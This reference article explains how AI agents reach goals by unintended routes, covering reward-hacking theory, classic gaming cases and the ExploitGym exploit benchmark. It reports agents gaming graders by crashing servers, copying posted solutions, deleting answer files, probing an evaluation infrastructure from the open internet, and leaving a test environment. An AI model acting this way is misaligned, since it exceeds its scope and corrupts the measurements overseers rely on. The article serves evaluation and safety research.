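# Whether autonomous AI agents find unintended routes around constraints, and how that differs from exploiting a known vulnerability

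## Background: agents, tasks, limits and software weaknesses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or browse the web. Developers and outside testers set agents practice tasks to find out what they can do, and some of these tasks are exercises in computer security. Suppose a tester asks an agent to break into a practice server through a flaw that security researchers have already documented, and to bring back a secret string as proof. If the agent works out how to use the flaw and returns the string, it has exploited a known vulnerability, as asked. If another agent comes across the string in a solution posted online and submits that, it has reached the goal by an unintended route. A program that checks only the string will pass both agents. The difference matters because the tester chose the break-in and picked a server for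 it, but never meant the agent to get the string online.

### The agent loop

An agent is built around a model, now usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or visit a web page by itself. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness, does that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among the usual tools, and notes that users often give the goal in ordinary language.

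OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that the company's coding agent follows. The scaffold turns the user's request into a prompt, the text given to the model. The model produces a response, which may include a call to a tool. The scaffold carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model responds again based on everything so far. If the task is to repair a broken program, the model's first response might be a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs them and returns an error message. The model's next commands open the file named in the message, edit it, and run the tests again. The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until it reaches a limit on time or steps.

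The designers supply a goal and some tools, but nobody writes this sequence in advance. It emerges from the loop, and the number of possible routes depends heavily on the tools. A tool that runs code allows a very large set of actions. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) therefore links code execution to many new and unintended ways of solving a task. The paper was written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

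An agent also works from messier information than a one-line task suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that a scaffold may merge emails, chat messages, documents and file listings into a single stream, and that the agent often has to infer the facts that matter for a decision because no one states them outright. A limit on what the agent may do can appear in the same stream, as one line of a policy document among hundreds of other lines.

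*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines several testing terms used in this report. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the full record of the attempt, including tool calls and intermediate results, is a transcript. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader is the program or model that decides whether the agent completed the task.

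### How training strengthens whatever scored

Developers first train a model on a large amount of text and then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or a person scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Because the adjustment depends on the score, a trick that earns a high score becomes more likely too, just as a legitimate solution would.

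In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) model an agent that, at each step, is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward R(*s*, *a*). Training pushes the agent to maximize the sum of these rewards. A separate performance function, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. When the two functions differ, the agent can earn a high reward while doing badly at what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem.

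In one of their miniature worlds, the agent's reward is 50 points for reaching a goal square, minus 1 point per step, and a box that it can push stands in its way. The performance function takes off a further 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, because the agent cannot then push it back. A route that jams the box into a corner and saves two steps would score two points higher on the reward than a route that keeps the box out of corners, but eight points lower on the performance function. The training algorithm uses only the reward, so it favours the route that jams the box.

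For language models the score often comes from a program that checks the answer, a method with the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the right one or run a set of tests. But such a checker is a stand-in for correctness. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes every false positive, meaning a wrong answer that the checker accepts, as a shortcut that training can reward. A coding agent that makes the tests pass without repairing the fault has found one. (Specification gaming is the general name for meeting the literal objective without the outcome its designers wanted, and reward hacking the name where a reward is involved.)

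Researchers disagree about how much training adds to a model's tendency to game a faulty checker. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, in one account training tolerates a faulty checker fairly well, and a model that games it learned the habit in earlier training. In the rival account, reinforcement amplifies even a trace of the habit. In both accounts, training on a score can strengthen a shortcut only after the model has happened on it or something close to it, because an attempt that never occurs can't be rewarded.

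### Sandboxes, and why they have openings

Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. The idea is older than AI agents. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources "except those for which the software is authorized". Somebody therefore has to decide which resources the software may use.

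In agent testing, a sandbox protects the outside world from the agent's mistakes. It also keeps the agent away from the answers, because if the agent could reach them, testers could no longer tell whether it can work them out itself.

Sealing the environment completely would serve both purposes, but it would often make the task impossible. An agent that has to run a program must often download the packages that program depends on, which is why CAISI allowed internet access on one coding test. An agent also needs files, such as instructions, the code it has to repair, and sometimes a copy of the software it is attacking, to study before trying the real target. If success means changing a running system, the grader needs a way to inspect that system.

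Most of these openings allow more than their purpose requires. A connection that can fetch a package can usually fetch other things from the same site. A folder of task files may also hold a file that somebody forgot to remove. Testers can narrow the openings, for instance by allowing downloads only from an approved list. But then someone has to maintain the list and the software that enforces it, and that software can have flaws.

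### Three kinds of constraint

A constraint can be anything that someone intends as a limit on how an agent reaches its goal, including a sandbox. It helps to sort constraints into stated rules, enforced barriers and unwritten assumptions. This grouping is original to this reference, though parts of it have precedents. NIST separates the explicit rules in a task's prompt from the implicit expectations around the task, and Leike and colleagues write of "implicit safety constraints".

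A couple who leave their home to a house-sitter for a week might write a note asking the sitter not to drive the car, whose keys hang by the door. The note is a stated rule. If they also lock the study and take the key, the locked door is an enforced barrier. They might not write that the sitter may not rent out the spare bedroom, because it doesn't occur to them that a sitter would, so that limit remains an unwritten assumption.

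An agent in a security exercise can face three kinds of limit. The prompt may forbid it to use the internet, a network setting may block outside connections, and the exercise's author may assume, without saying so, that the agent will solve the exercise instead of looking up the answer. The classic example of an unwritten assumption in AI safety is a robot that has to move a box across a room. Leike and colleagues observe that we want it to do so without breaking a vase in its path, although the objective covers only moving the box.

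These limits fail in different ways. A stated rule does nothing to stop an agent that ignores it. An enforced barrier works whatever the agent is inclined to do, until the agent finds a gap. An unwritten assumption holds only if the agent infers it or never comes across a way to violate it. Writing down every assumption would be an endless task, and Leike and colleagues call that approach labour-intensive and brittle.

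A limit can change from one kind to another. Hamin and Edelman advise testers to put clear rules in their prompts and to close loopholes in the design of their tasks, which amounts to turning assumptions into rules and barriers. The reverse can also happen unnoticed. If a team wrongly believes it has cut off a network connection, it has only an assumption where it thinks it has a barrier.

### Vulnerabilities, CVE numbers and zero-days

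In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw or misconfiguration that lets someone do what a computer system should prevent, and an exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of it. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists about twenty definitions from official publications. Some cover only software errors, but the more common ones also include weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls, so a password left in a readable file can be a vulnerability just as a programming mistake can.

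When someone finds a flaw in software that other people use, the flaw may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the finder contacts either the CVE programme's assignment team or one of the organisations authorised to assign numbers, many of which are software vendors. That body decides whether the flaw qualifies and publishes a description of the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The MITRE corporation maintains the list, which dates from 1999 and is open to anyone. Each vulnerability in the catalogue has one record, so specialists can be sure they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*.

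A CVE number identifies a documented flaw, but the flaw may not have been fixed, and a server may run the affected version long after the record appears. A system can also have serious flaws without CVE numbers. The CVE list covers flaws in particular code bases, such as applications and shared libraries, so a laboratory's mistake in its own sandbox settings would not ordinarily get an entry, however serious.

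A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those responsible for the software when someone first exploits it, though the attacker may have known about it for years. Bengio and colleagues explain that the name refers to the "zero days" the provider has had to fix it. The wording in NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* is looser: the vulnerability is "previously unknown", but the entry does not specify to whom. Once the flaw becomes public, it is no longer a zero-day, and an agent may be able to read about it.

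### Flags, graders and refusals

Many tests of these skills use the capture-the-flag format from competitions for human hackers. A competitor must exploit a vulnerable system or closely examine software to find and submit a hidden string, the flag. The format suits AI testing because the grader only has to compare two strings, which is fast, cheap and unambiguous. Other security tasks have no flag. In CVE-Bench, a set of tasks built on documented flaws, the agent must use the flaw to cause a particular effect on a target server, and the scoring system keeps checking whether the effect has occurred.

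Neither check examines the route the agent took. A flag is the same string whether the agent extracted it from the server or copied it from a web page, and CAISI notes that many old competition challenges have public write-ups. To check the route, a tester also has to examine the transcript. Anthropic describes graders, some of them language models, that can do this, but they cost more than a string comparison and need checking against human judgement.

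A security test can also fail to measure what a model can do if the model refuses to take part. Developers train models to refuse many requests for help with attacks, and may add filters that block such requests or the answers to them. Testers therefore often use a version of the model that refuses less often, because they want to know what the model could do for somebody who had got past the safeguards.

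An agent takes an unintended route around a constraint only if it has both the capability to find the route and the propensity to use it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young roughly define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, an account that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) traces to philosophical work by Harding and Sharadin and by Burden. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes propensity as what a system tends to do. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open the neighbours' front door but not the propensity. When no unintended route turns up in a test, the tester can't tell from the score whether the agent lacked the skill or had it and didn't use it.

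Propensities are also matters of degree, because the same agent can behave differently from one trial to the next. If it takes a certain route with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing that route at least once in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a route with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 5% in 50 trials and about 63% in 1,000, so a small test can miss a route that the agent later takes in heavy use.

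Reducing a model's refusals lets testers see more of what it can do, but makes its propensities harder to measure. The change may weaken other tendencies that would have restrained the released version, besides the tendency to decline a task at the outset. An agent's behavior in such a test is good evidence of its capability but weaker evidence of how the released model would behave. How much weaker depends on exactly what the testers changed.

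## What makes a route unintended

An unintended route is a way of reaching a goal that the task's designers did not mean to permit, whether or not they foresaw it. Copying a flag from a web page is a clear example. Many cases are less clear because someone has to work out what the designers meant, and researchers draw the line in different places.

### Three definitions

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues for the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. An earlier post,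 *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor.

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, base their definition of cheating on what a tester needs. They say a model cheats on an evaluation when it exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the testers built it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a fault in the automatic scoring. The definition doesn't depend on rules or on what the model understands, so a model can cheat without disobeying anyone.

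The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, bases its definition of cheating on what a task permits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that a model takes to reach its goal by a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution. A task's scope is the set of systems the agent may use and actions it may take. AISI's use of the term does not imply that the model meant to deceive anybody.

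The three definitions give different results for an incident that AISI reports. A misconfiguration had made one of its security tasks impossible to solve. The agent kept trying, and at one point it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. By AISI's definition the agent cheated, because the infrastructure was out of scope and an attempt is enough. By CAISI's definition, read literally, it did not cheat, because it never solved the task and so produced no misleading score. The incident was not specification gaming either, because the agent had not met the literal objective of finding a flag.

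The definitions split differently on a case from CAISI's logs. On tasks built around documented flaws, some models crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw. CAISI counts this as grader gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' definition also covers it, because the grader recorded a success that the designers would not recognise as one. AISI's definition covers it only if the scope or the rules excluded crashing the server, and the agent's task was to attack that server.

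The definitions disagree about a hypothetical agent that goes online against an explicit rule, checks the spelling of a common command, and then breaks into the server as the designers intended. AISI's definition covers this case, but Krakovna and colleagues' does not, because the agent achieves the intended outcome. CAISI's covers it only if looking up the spelling changes what the test measures, which it probably doesn't.

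The groups disagree because each wants to protect something different, whether the outcome, the score, or the limits on the agent's actions. For studying routes around constraints, AISI's definition has the advantage of classifying an attempt the same way whether or not it worked. But it relies on someone having defined the scope well, so it may miss an agent that violates an unwritten assumption. CAISI's definition is better at catching that agent.

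### A mathematical version

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the gap between objective and intention a mathematical form. They compare two reward functions. The true reward captures what the designers want, like the hidden performance function in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, and the proxy is the reward that training maximizes. A policy is a rule for how the agent acts in each state, possibly with some randomness. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each function. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

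J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

For some pair of policies in the set, switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two reward functions are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. One possible proxy awards a point for the attic only, and another awards one each for the attic and the bedroom.

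| Policy | Attic-only proxy | Attic-and-bedroom proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the attic-only proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable. With the attic-and-bedroom proxy, the robot might neglect the kitchen, but no switch between combinations of rooms raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

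That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that tosses a coin, then cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails, has an expected reward of 0.5 on both measures. Switching from the kitchen to the coin therefore raises the attic-and-bedroom proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by the same amount.

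Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward is nearly always hackable in an environment with finitely many states and actions, when all policies, including random ones, are considered. Two reward functions are unhackable in this setting only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. A nontrivial proxy is therefore hackable if it leaves out anything that affects how the true reward ranks policies.

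The proof is short if a policy may choose at random, at the start, which of two plans to follow throughout. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any policy π therefore matches the mixture on the proxy at one value of λ, α, and on the true reward at one value, β. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them would score higher than π on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair would be hackable. If α were larger, such a mixture would score lower on the proxy and higher on the true reward, which is the same contradiction. So α equals β for every policy, and both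 functions rank policies in the same order. For policies that depend only on the current state, this mixing argument fails and the proof is longer, but the result is the same. The result also holds among near-optimal policies alone, or among policies with very little randomness.

When the list of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem that showed this. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, and the corrected theorem requires that the policies' counts not all lie on one line. Two policies never meet this condition. If one of them scores higher under the true reward, any non-trivial proxy must either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverse the order, which makes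 it hackable.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice, and they call their definition arguably too strict. For example, it counts a proxy for dishwashing as hackable because some conceivable policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and also notes that it is strict.

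For constraints, a more serious limitation is that the definition compares only total reward and doesn't distinguish forbidden means from permitted ones. A robot that forces a locked door and then cleans all three rooms earns three points of true reward, the same as a robot that used the key. Including a penalty for forced doors in the true reward would fix this. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that generates its reward. They note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, provided that the effects of tampering show up in the state. But someone must first decide which means to penalize, because the definition doesn't specify which are forbidden.

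### Four cases from before language-model agents

Widely shared stories of reward hacking are often simplified. The original accounts show more clearly which constraint failed in each case, and whether the system exploited a software fault or merely did something people had assumed it wouldn't do.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent whose route violated only an assumption. OpenAI trained the agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent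 more than human players. The agent did not need a fault in the game, which awarded it points for targets as it did for any player.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which an assumption about isolation failed. The experiment used an evolutionary algorithm, not an agent in the modern sense. The algorithm generated circuits made of ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, tested each one on real hardware, and bred new candidates from those that scored best. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. Transistors almost never form an oscillator by chance, so to get the process going he gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

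Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to score well. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The circuits did not break through any barrier, because their separation from the rest of the room was only an assumption. Among other surprises, Bird and Layzell report that one circuit stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite extensive filtering of the mains supply.

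A software fault did play a part in the case of the Atari game Q\*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it with another evolutionary method, which tested 798 randomly altered copies of a network in each round and combined the best 50. One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The game's code should have ended the level, so this was an enforced barrier with a gap in it. The agent didn't get through the gap reliably, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs.

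*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand anecdotes, puts the previous record at around 24,000 points. It also reports that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

A second Q\*bert agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms. Lehman and colleagues write that the agent exploited a known bug in which the game failed to deduct a life, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent did lose a life and earned it back with the points for killing the enemy. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the agent may not have needed a bug, because the scoring rule itself made jumping off worthwhile.

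*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an experiment that mixes the two kinds of failure. Researchers at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area before the seekers could move. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to step from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.

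This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let agents move whether or not they were on the ground, and any box they held moved with them. Nobody had programmed a rule that agents must stand on the ground to move, so the limit was only an assumption. Other tricks depended on faults in the simulated physics, where the software should have enforced a limit but failed to. Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised the results, lists hiders that exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

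Baker and colleagues also found hiders running away from the play area behind boxes. Their environment deducts 10 points from agents that stray too far outside an 18-metre square. Such a penalty lowers an agent's score for taking a route, but it doesn't block the route or give the agent a rule it could read.

None of the four cases involved a stated rule, because none of these systems could read one. None of the systems damaged the test itself either, but Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved program that did. Researchers scored the evolving programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs.

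Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the same underlying failure is involved when agents exploit bugs in games and simulators and when they exploit security vulnerabilities. Someone who sets an AI system to optimise traffic might wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no bugs or security vulnerabilities for the agent to discover, probably without realising that this is an assumption. An agent that escapes through a hole in its sandbox resembles the Q\*bert agent in this respect, although the software around it matters much more.

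### Surprising routes that designers welcome

All four cases surprised the researchers, but a route can be surprising without being unintended. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished human experts, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win by legal moves, and this one was legal and proved pivotal to its win.

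Lehman and colleagues likewise set apart "legitimate solutions" that go beyond what the experimenters expected. In one of their stories, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They had a program search in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touches the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. That gait served the exercise's purpose of collecting as many different ways of walking as possible.

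It is also common for a route to be unintended even though the designers foresaw it. Testers at CAISI have read transcripts in which models search the web for solutions to security challenges. If another model does this, its route will be unintended but foreseen. The narrower term "unanticipated route" covers only unintended routes that the designers also failed to foresee, such as the boat's use of the lagoon. The difference matters because testers can forbid or block a foreseen route before the trial starts, but have only general precautions against an unanticipated one.

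### When the objective was right and the goal was wrong

An AI system can also do the wrong thing competently when its reward contains no error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that received correct feedback throughout training but behave in a new situation as though they were pursuing a goal nobody intended.

In the main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it doesn't know at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, it learned to follow an expert, a programmed partner that always took the correct order. When the expert was replaced with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative rewards, even though it could observe them. Following the partner and visiting the spheres correctly had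 been the same behaviour in training, so training did not favour one over the other.

Shah and colleagues require that the system keep its skills. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as an ordinary failure to generalize. They attribute a goal to a system if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, and they make no claim about what goes on inside it.

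Goal misgeneralization differs from specification gaming in the score the agent gets. The boat in the lagoon had an excellent score despite a bad result, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert had both a bad score and a bad result. Because that agent did not reach the goal, its behaviour is not an unintended route in the sense used here. The remedies differ too. Correcting the boat's behaviour would have required a reward that counted progress around the course. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. It went on collecting shields long after it had destroyed the monsters, when it should have turned to collecting apples. An agent trained with the same reward in episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

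The score is less helpful with a language-model agent that works for a customer, because there may be no reward to look at. Suppose such an agent edits a test instead of repairing the program. A faulty checker may have rewarded it for doing this in training. Or all its checkers may have been sound, and it learned to make tests pass when only a real repair could do that. The customer sees the same unintended route either way, but the developer would need to know what happened in training to fix the cause.

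### Is "intended" only hindsight?

Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that there is no objective way to distinguish the two types. A sceptic could go further and argue that people call whatever they dislike "unintended" after the event.

Some of the historical record supports the sceptic. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of six stages in their agents' growing skill, but later in the same paper they list it among exploits they would like future environments to rule out. Bird and Layzell value their radio as only the second device to develop its own sensors in a way comparable to natural evolution, although it failed as an oscillator. Krakovna and colleagues observe that someone who uses Atari games only to compare training algorithms need not care whether the agent exploited a loophole.

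Specifying whose intention is at issue, and for which task, removes some of the difficulty. Layzell asked for an oscillator, so the radio was an unintended result, and it remained one after its makers found it interesting for another reason. Someone who values the Q\*bert agent as proof of a powerful search method and someone who wanted an agent that plays the game well can agree that it took a route the game's programmers never meant to offer.

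People can also have a clear intention before they find a way to measure it. Lehman and colleagues describe how a researcher named Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump as high as possible. The first formula scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah changed the formula to track the block that had started nearest the ground. Evolution then produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot into the air and toppled over head first. Krcah wanted jumping both times and changed only the formula, so it would be odd to say that the intention appeared after the result.

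Testers can go further and record what they intend before a trial. AISI gives each of its security tasks a scope and a set of rules, so a reviewer can check the transcript against them regardless of whether anyone likes the outcome. Even in the task that AISI accidentally made impossible, AISI's evaluation infrastructure was out of scope before the agent approached it. CAISI's definition requires a different record, a statement of what the task should measure. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark have standard expectations about what agents may use, so that different testers apply the same limits.

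Such records can't settle questions that nobody had considered. Baker and colleagues probably had no view, before training began, on whether a seeker may move without touching the ground. If they had none, there is no earlier intention to discover, and their later verdict on box surfing is a decision about future experiments. It would be more accurate to call the first instance undetermined than a violation.

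The sceptic may also ask about routes the designers would have approved if asked. The answer depends on the kind of limit in place. Suppose the owners' cat falls ill and the house-sitter, whose note says not to drive the car, drives it to a vet. The owners are delighted, but the sitter still broke the rule, and an agent that did the equivalent would have cheated by AISI's definition. The owners' approval is a good reason not to blame the sitter, but it came too late to be permission. If the note had also told the sitter to use the car in an emergency, the trip would have had permission in advance, even though nobody foresaw a sick cat. Move 37 had similar permission under the rules of Go.

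An unwritten limit, by contrast, can be judged only by whether the people who set the task would probably approve of the route. No note told the sitter not to rent out the spare bedroom, so that limit exists only if the owners would object. Hindsight distorts these judgements the most, because designers who already know how a route turned out will find it hard to say what they would have thought beforehand. A tester can reduce the problem by describing the route, without its result, to people who know the purpose of the task and haven't seen the trial. If they disagree, the tester should record the case as unclear and not count it towards either side.

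Unwritten limits are harder to rely on in security exercises than in most tasks. In ordinary work, a tester can rely on the general understanding that one doesn't break into other people's computers. An exercise that asks for a break-in makes an exception for one target, and the agent has to infer how far that exception extends. Another machine on the same network might be part of the exercise, or it might belong to the laboratory. If the scope names the permitted target, nobody has to guess what the designers would have approved.

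## What it means to exploit a known vulnerability

A security benchmark is a fixed set of exercises that testers use to compare agents. Its designers can make their intent clearer by naming both the target and the flaw, so that the agent has to use one documented weakness on one machine. Testers still have to work out how an agent succeeded, and the result may not apply to weaknesses outside the set.

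### What an agent in ExploitGym receives

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks built from real flaws in old versions of software, which the maintainers have since fixed. Of these, 520 come from ordinary applications and libraries, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Accounts of the ExploitGym benchmark differ on whether the agent has to discover the flaw it exploits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the benchmark as a measure of whether a model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities. The paper by Wang and colleagues describes a narrower task. By default, the agent receives the program's source code and a compiled copy, a written description of the flaw, and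 an input that triggers it, but not the patch, which would reveal the root cause. The agent only has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes the benchmark as the paper does.

At this point the agent still has most of the work to do, because an input that triggers a flaw may only crash the program. Success in ExploitGym requires unauthorised code execution, which means running commands with privileges that the system should have denied.

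In one task, the supplied input crashed a debugging version of the browser engine but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. An agent running GPT-5.4 worked out the cause of the crash and changed the input until the ordinary version revealed data it should have kept private. The agent then gained more control in stages until it could run a command that returned the flag. The task had several standard defences switched off, and the attack failed when Wang and colleagues switched them back on, so it would not have worked against a browser in normal use.

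The researchers took some care over how much to reveal. Some of the kernel flaws already had a complete exploit, which they cut down to the part that triggers the flaw. Some flaws in ordinary software had no triggering input, so the researchers had an AI agent write one and checked it by hand.

### How the designers check the route

Each target holds a newly generated flag that an agent should be able to read only after running code without authorisation. Wang and colleagues removed built-in functions that would have exposed the flag without an exploit, and left out programs in which ordinary input can run commands. They also limited the agents' internet access to a short list of sites for installing software, partly so agents could not search the web for answers.

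None of this guarantees that an agent used the assigned flaw, since old software often has several. Wang and colleagues therefore count a flag as a success only if a judge, itself an AI agent, examines the full transcript and the exploit and finds that the attack relied on the assigned flaw. The judge should reject an attack through a different flaw, and also a copy of a known public exploit. (A check of this kind would also catch the agents in CAISI's logs that crashed a server instead of exploiting its flaw.)

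To check the judges' reliability, two of the researchers labelled 59 successful attempts themselves and set aside one that neither could decide. The labels from a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched theirs on all of the other 58. Those from a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56, and both times it wrongly accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw. The researchers normally ran both judges and had people settle disagreements. For Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, they used only the Claude-based judge, so those models' counts may be slightly too high.

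The table gives the results for the seven models in the paper, with a limit of two hours per task. The first three columns of figures come from runs with the standard defences off. For the last column, the researchers reran each success with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the assigned flaw | By another route | Assigned flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 45 |
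| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The agents captured 575 flags, 206 of them (36%) by a route other than the assigned vulnerability. Counting flags alone would have credited GPT-5.5 with 90 more successes than it achieved on the intended task.

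Wang and colleagues found two recurring patterns in the transcripts. More often, an agent studying the assigned flaw noticed a more useful one nearby and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided it could not exploit the assigned flaw and began to search the rest of the program for another. The researchers treat both as evidence of skill but don't count them as successes, because they want to compare agents on the same flaw and because defenders often need to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. In the terms used here, these routes were unintended but foreseen, since the designers had built a judge to catch them.

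### Current scores

ExploitGym scores have risen quickly. In the May 2026 paper, the best model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%. By September, OpenAI was reporting 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same comparison, OpenAI reported 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, 28.4% for Mythos 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5.

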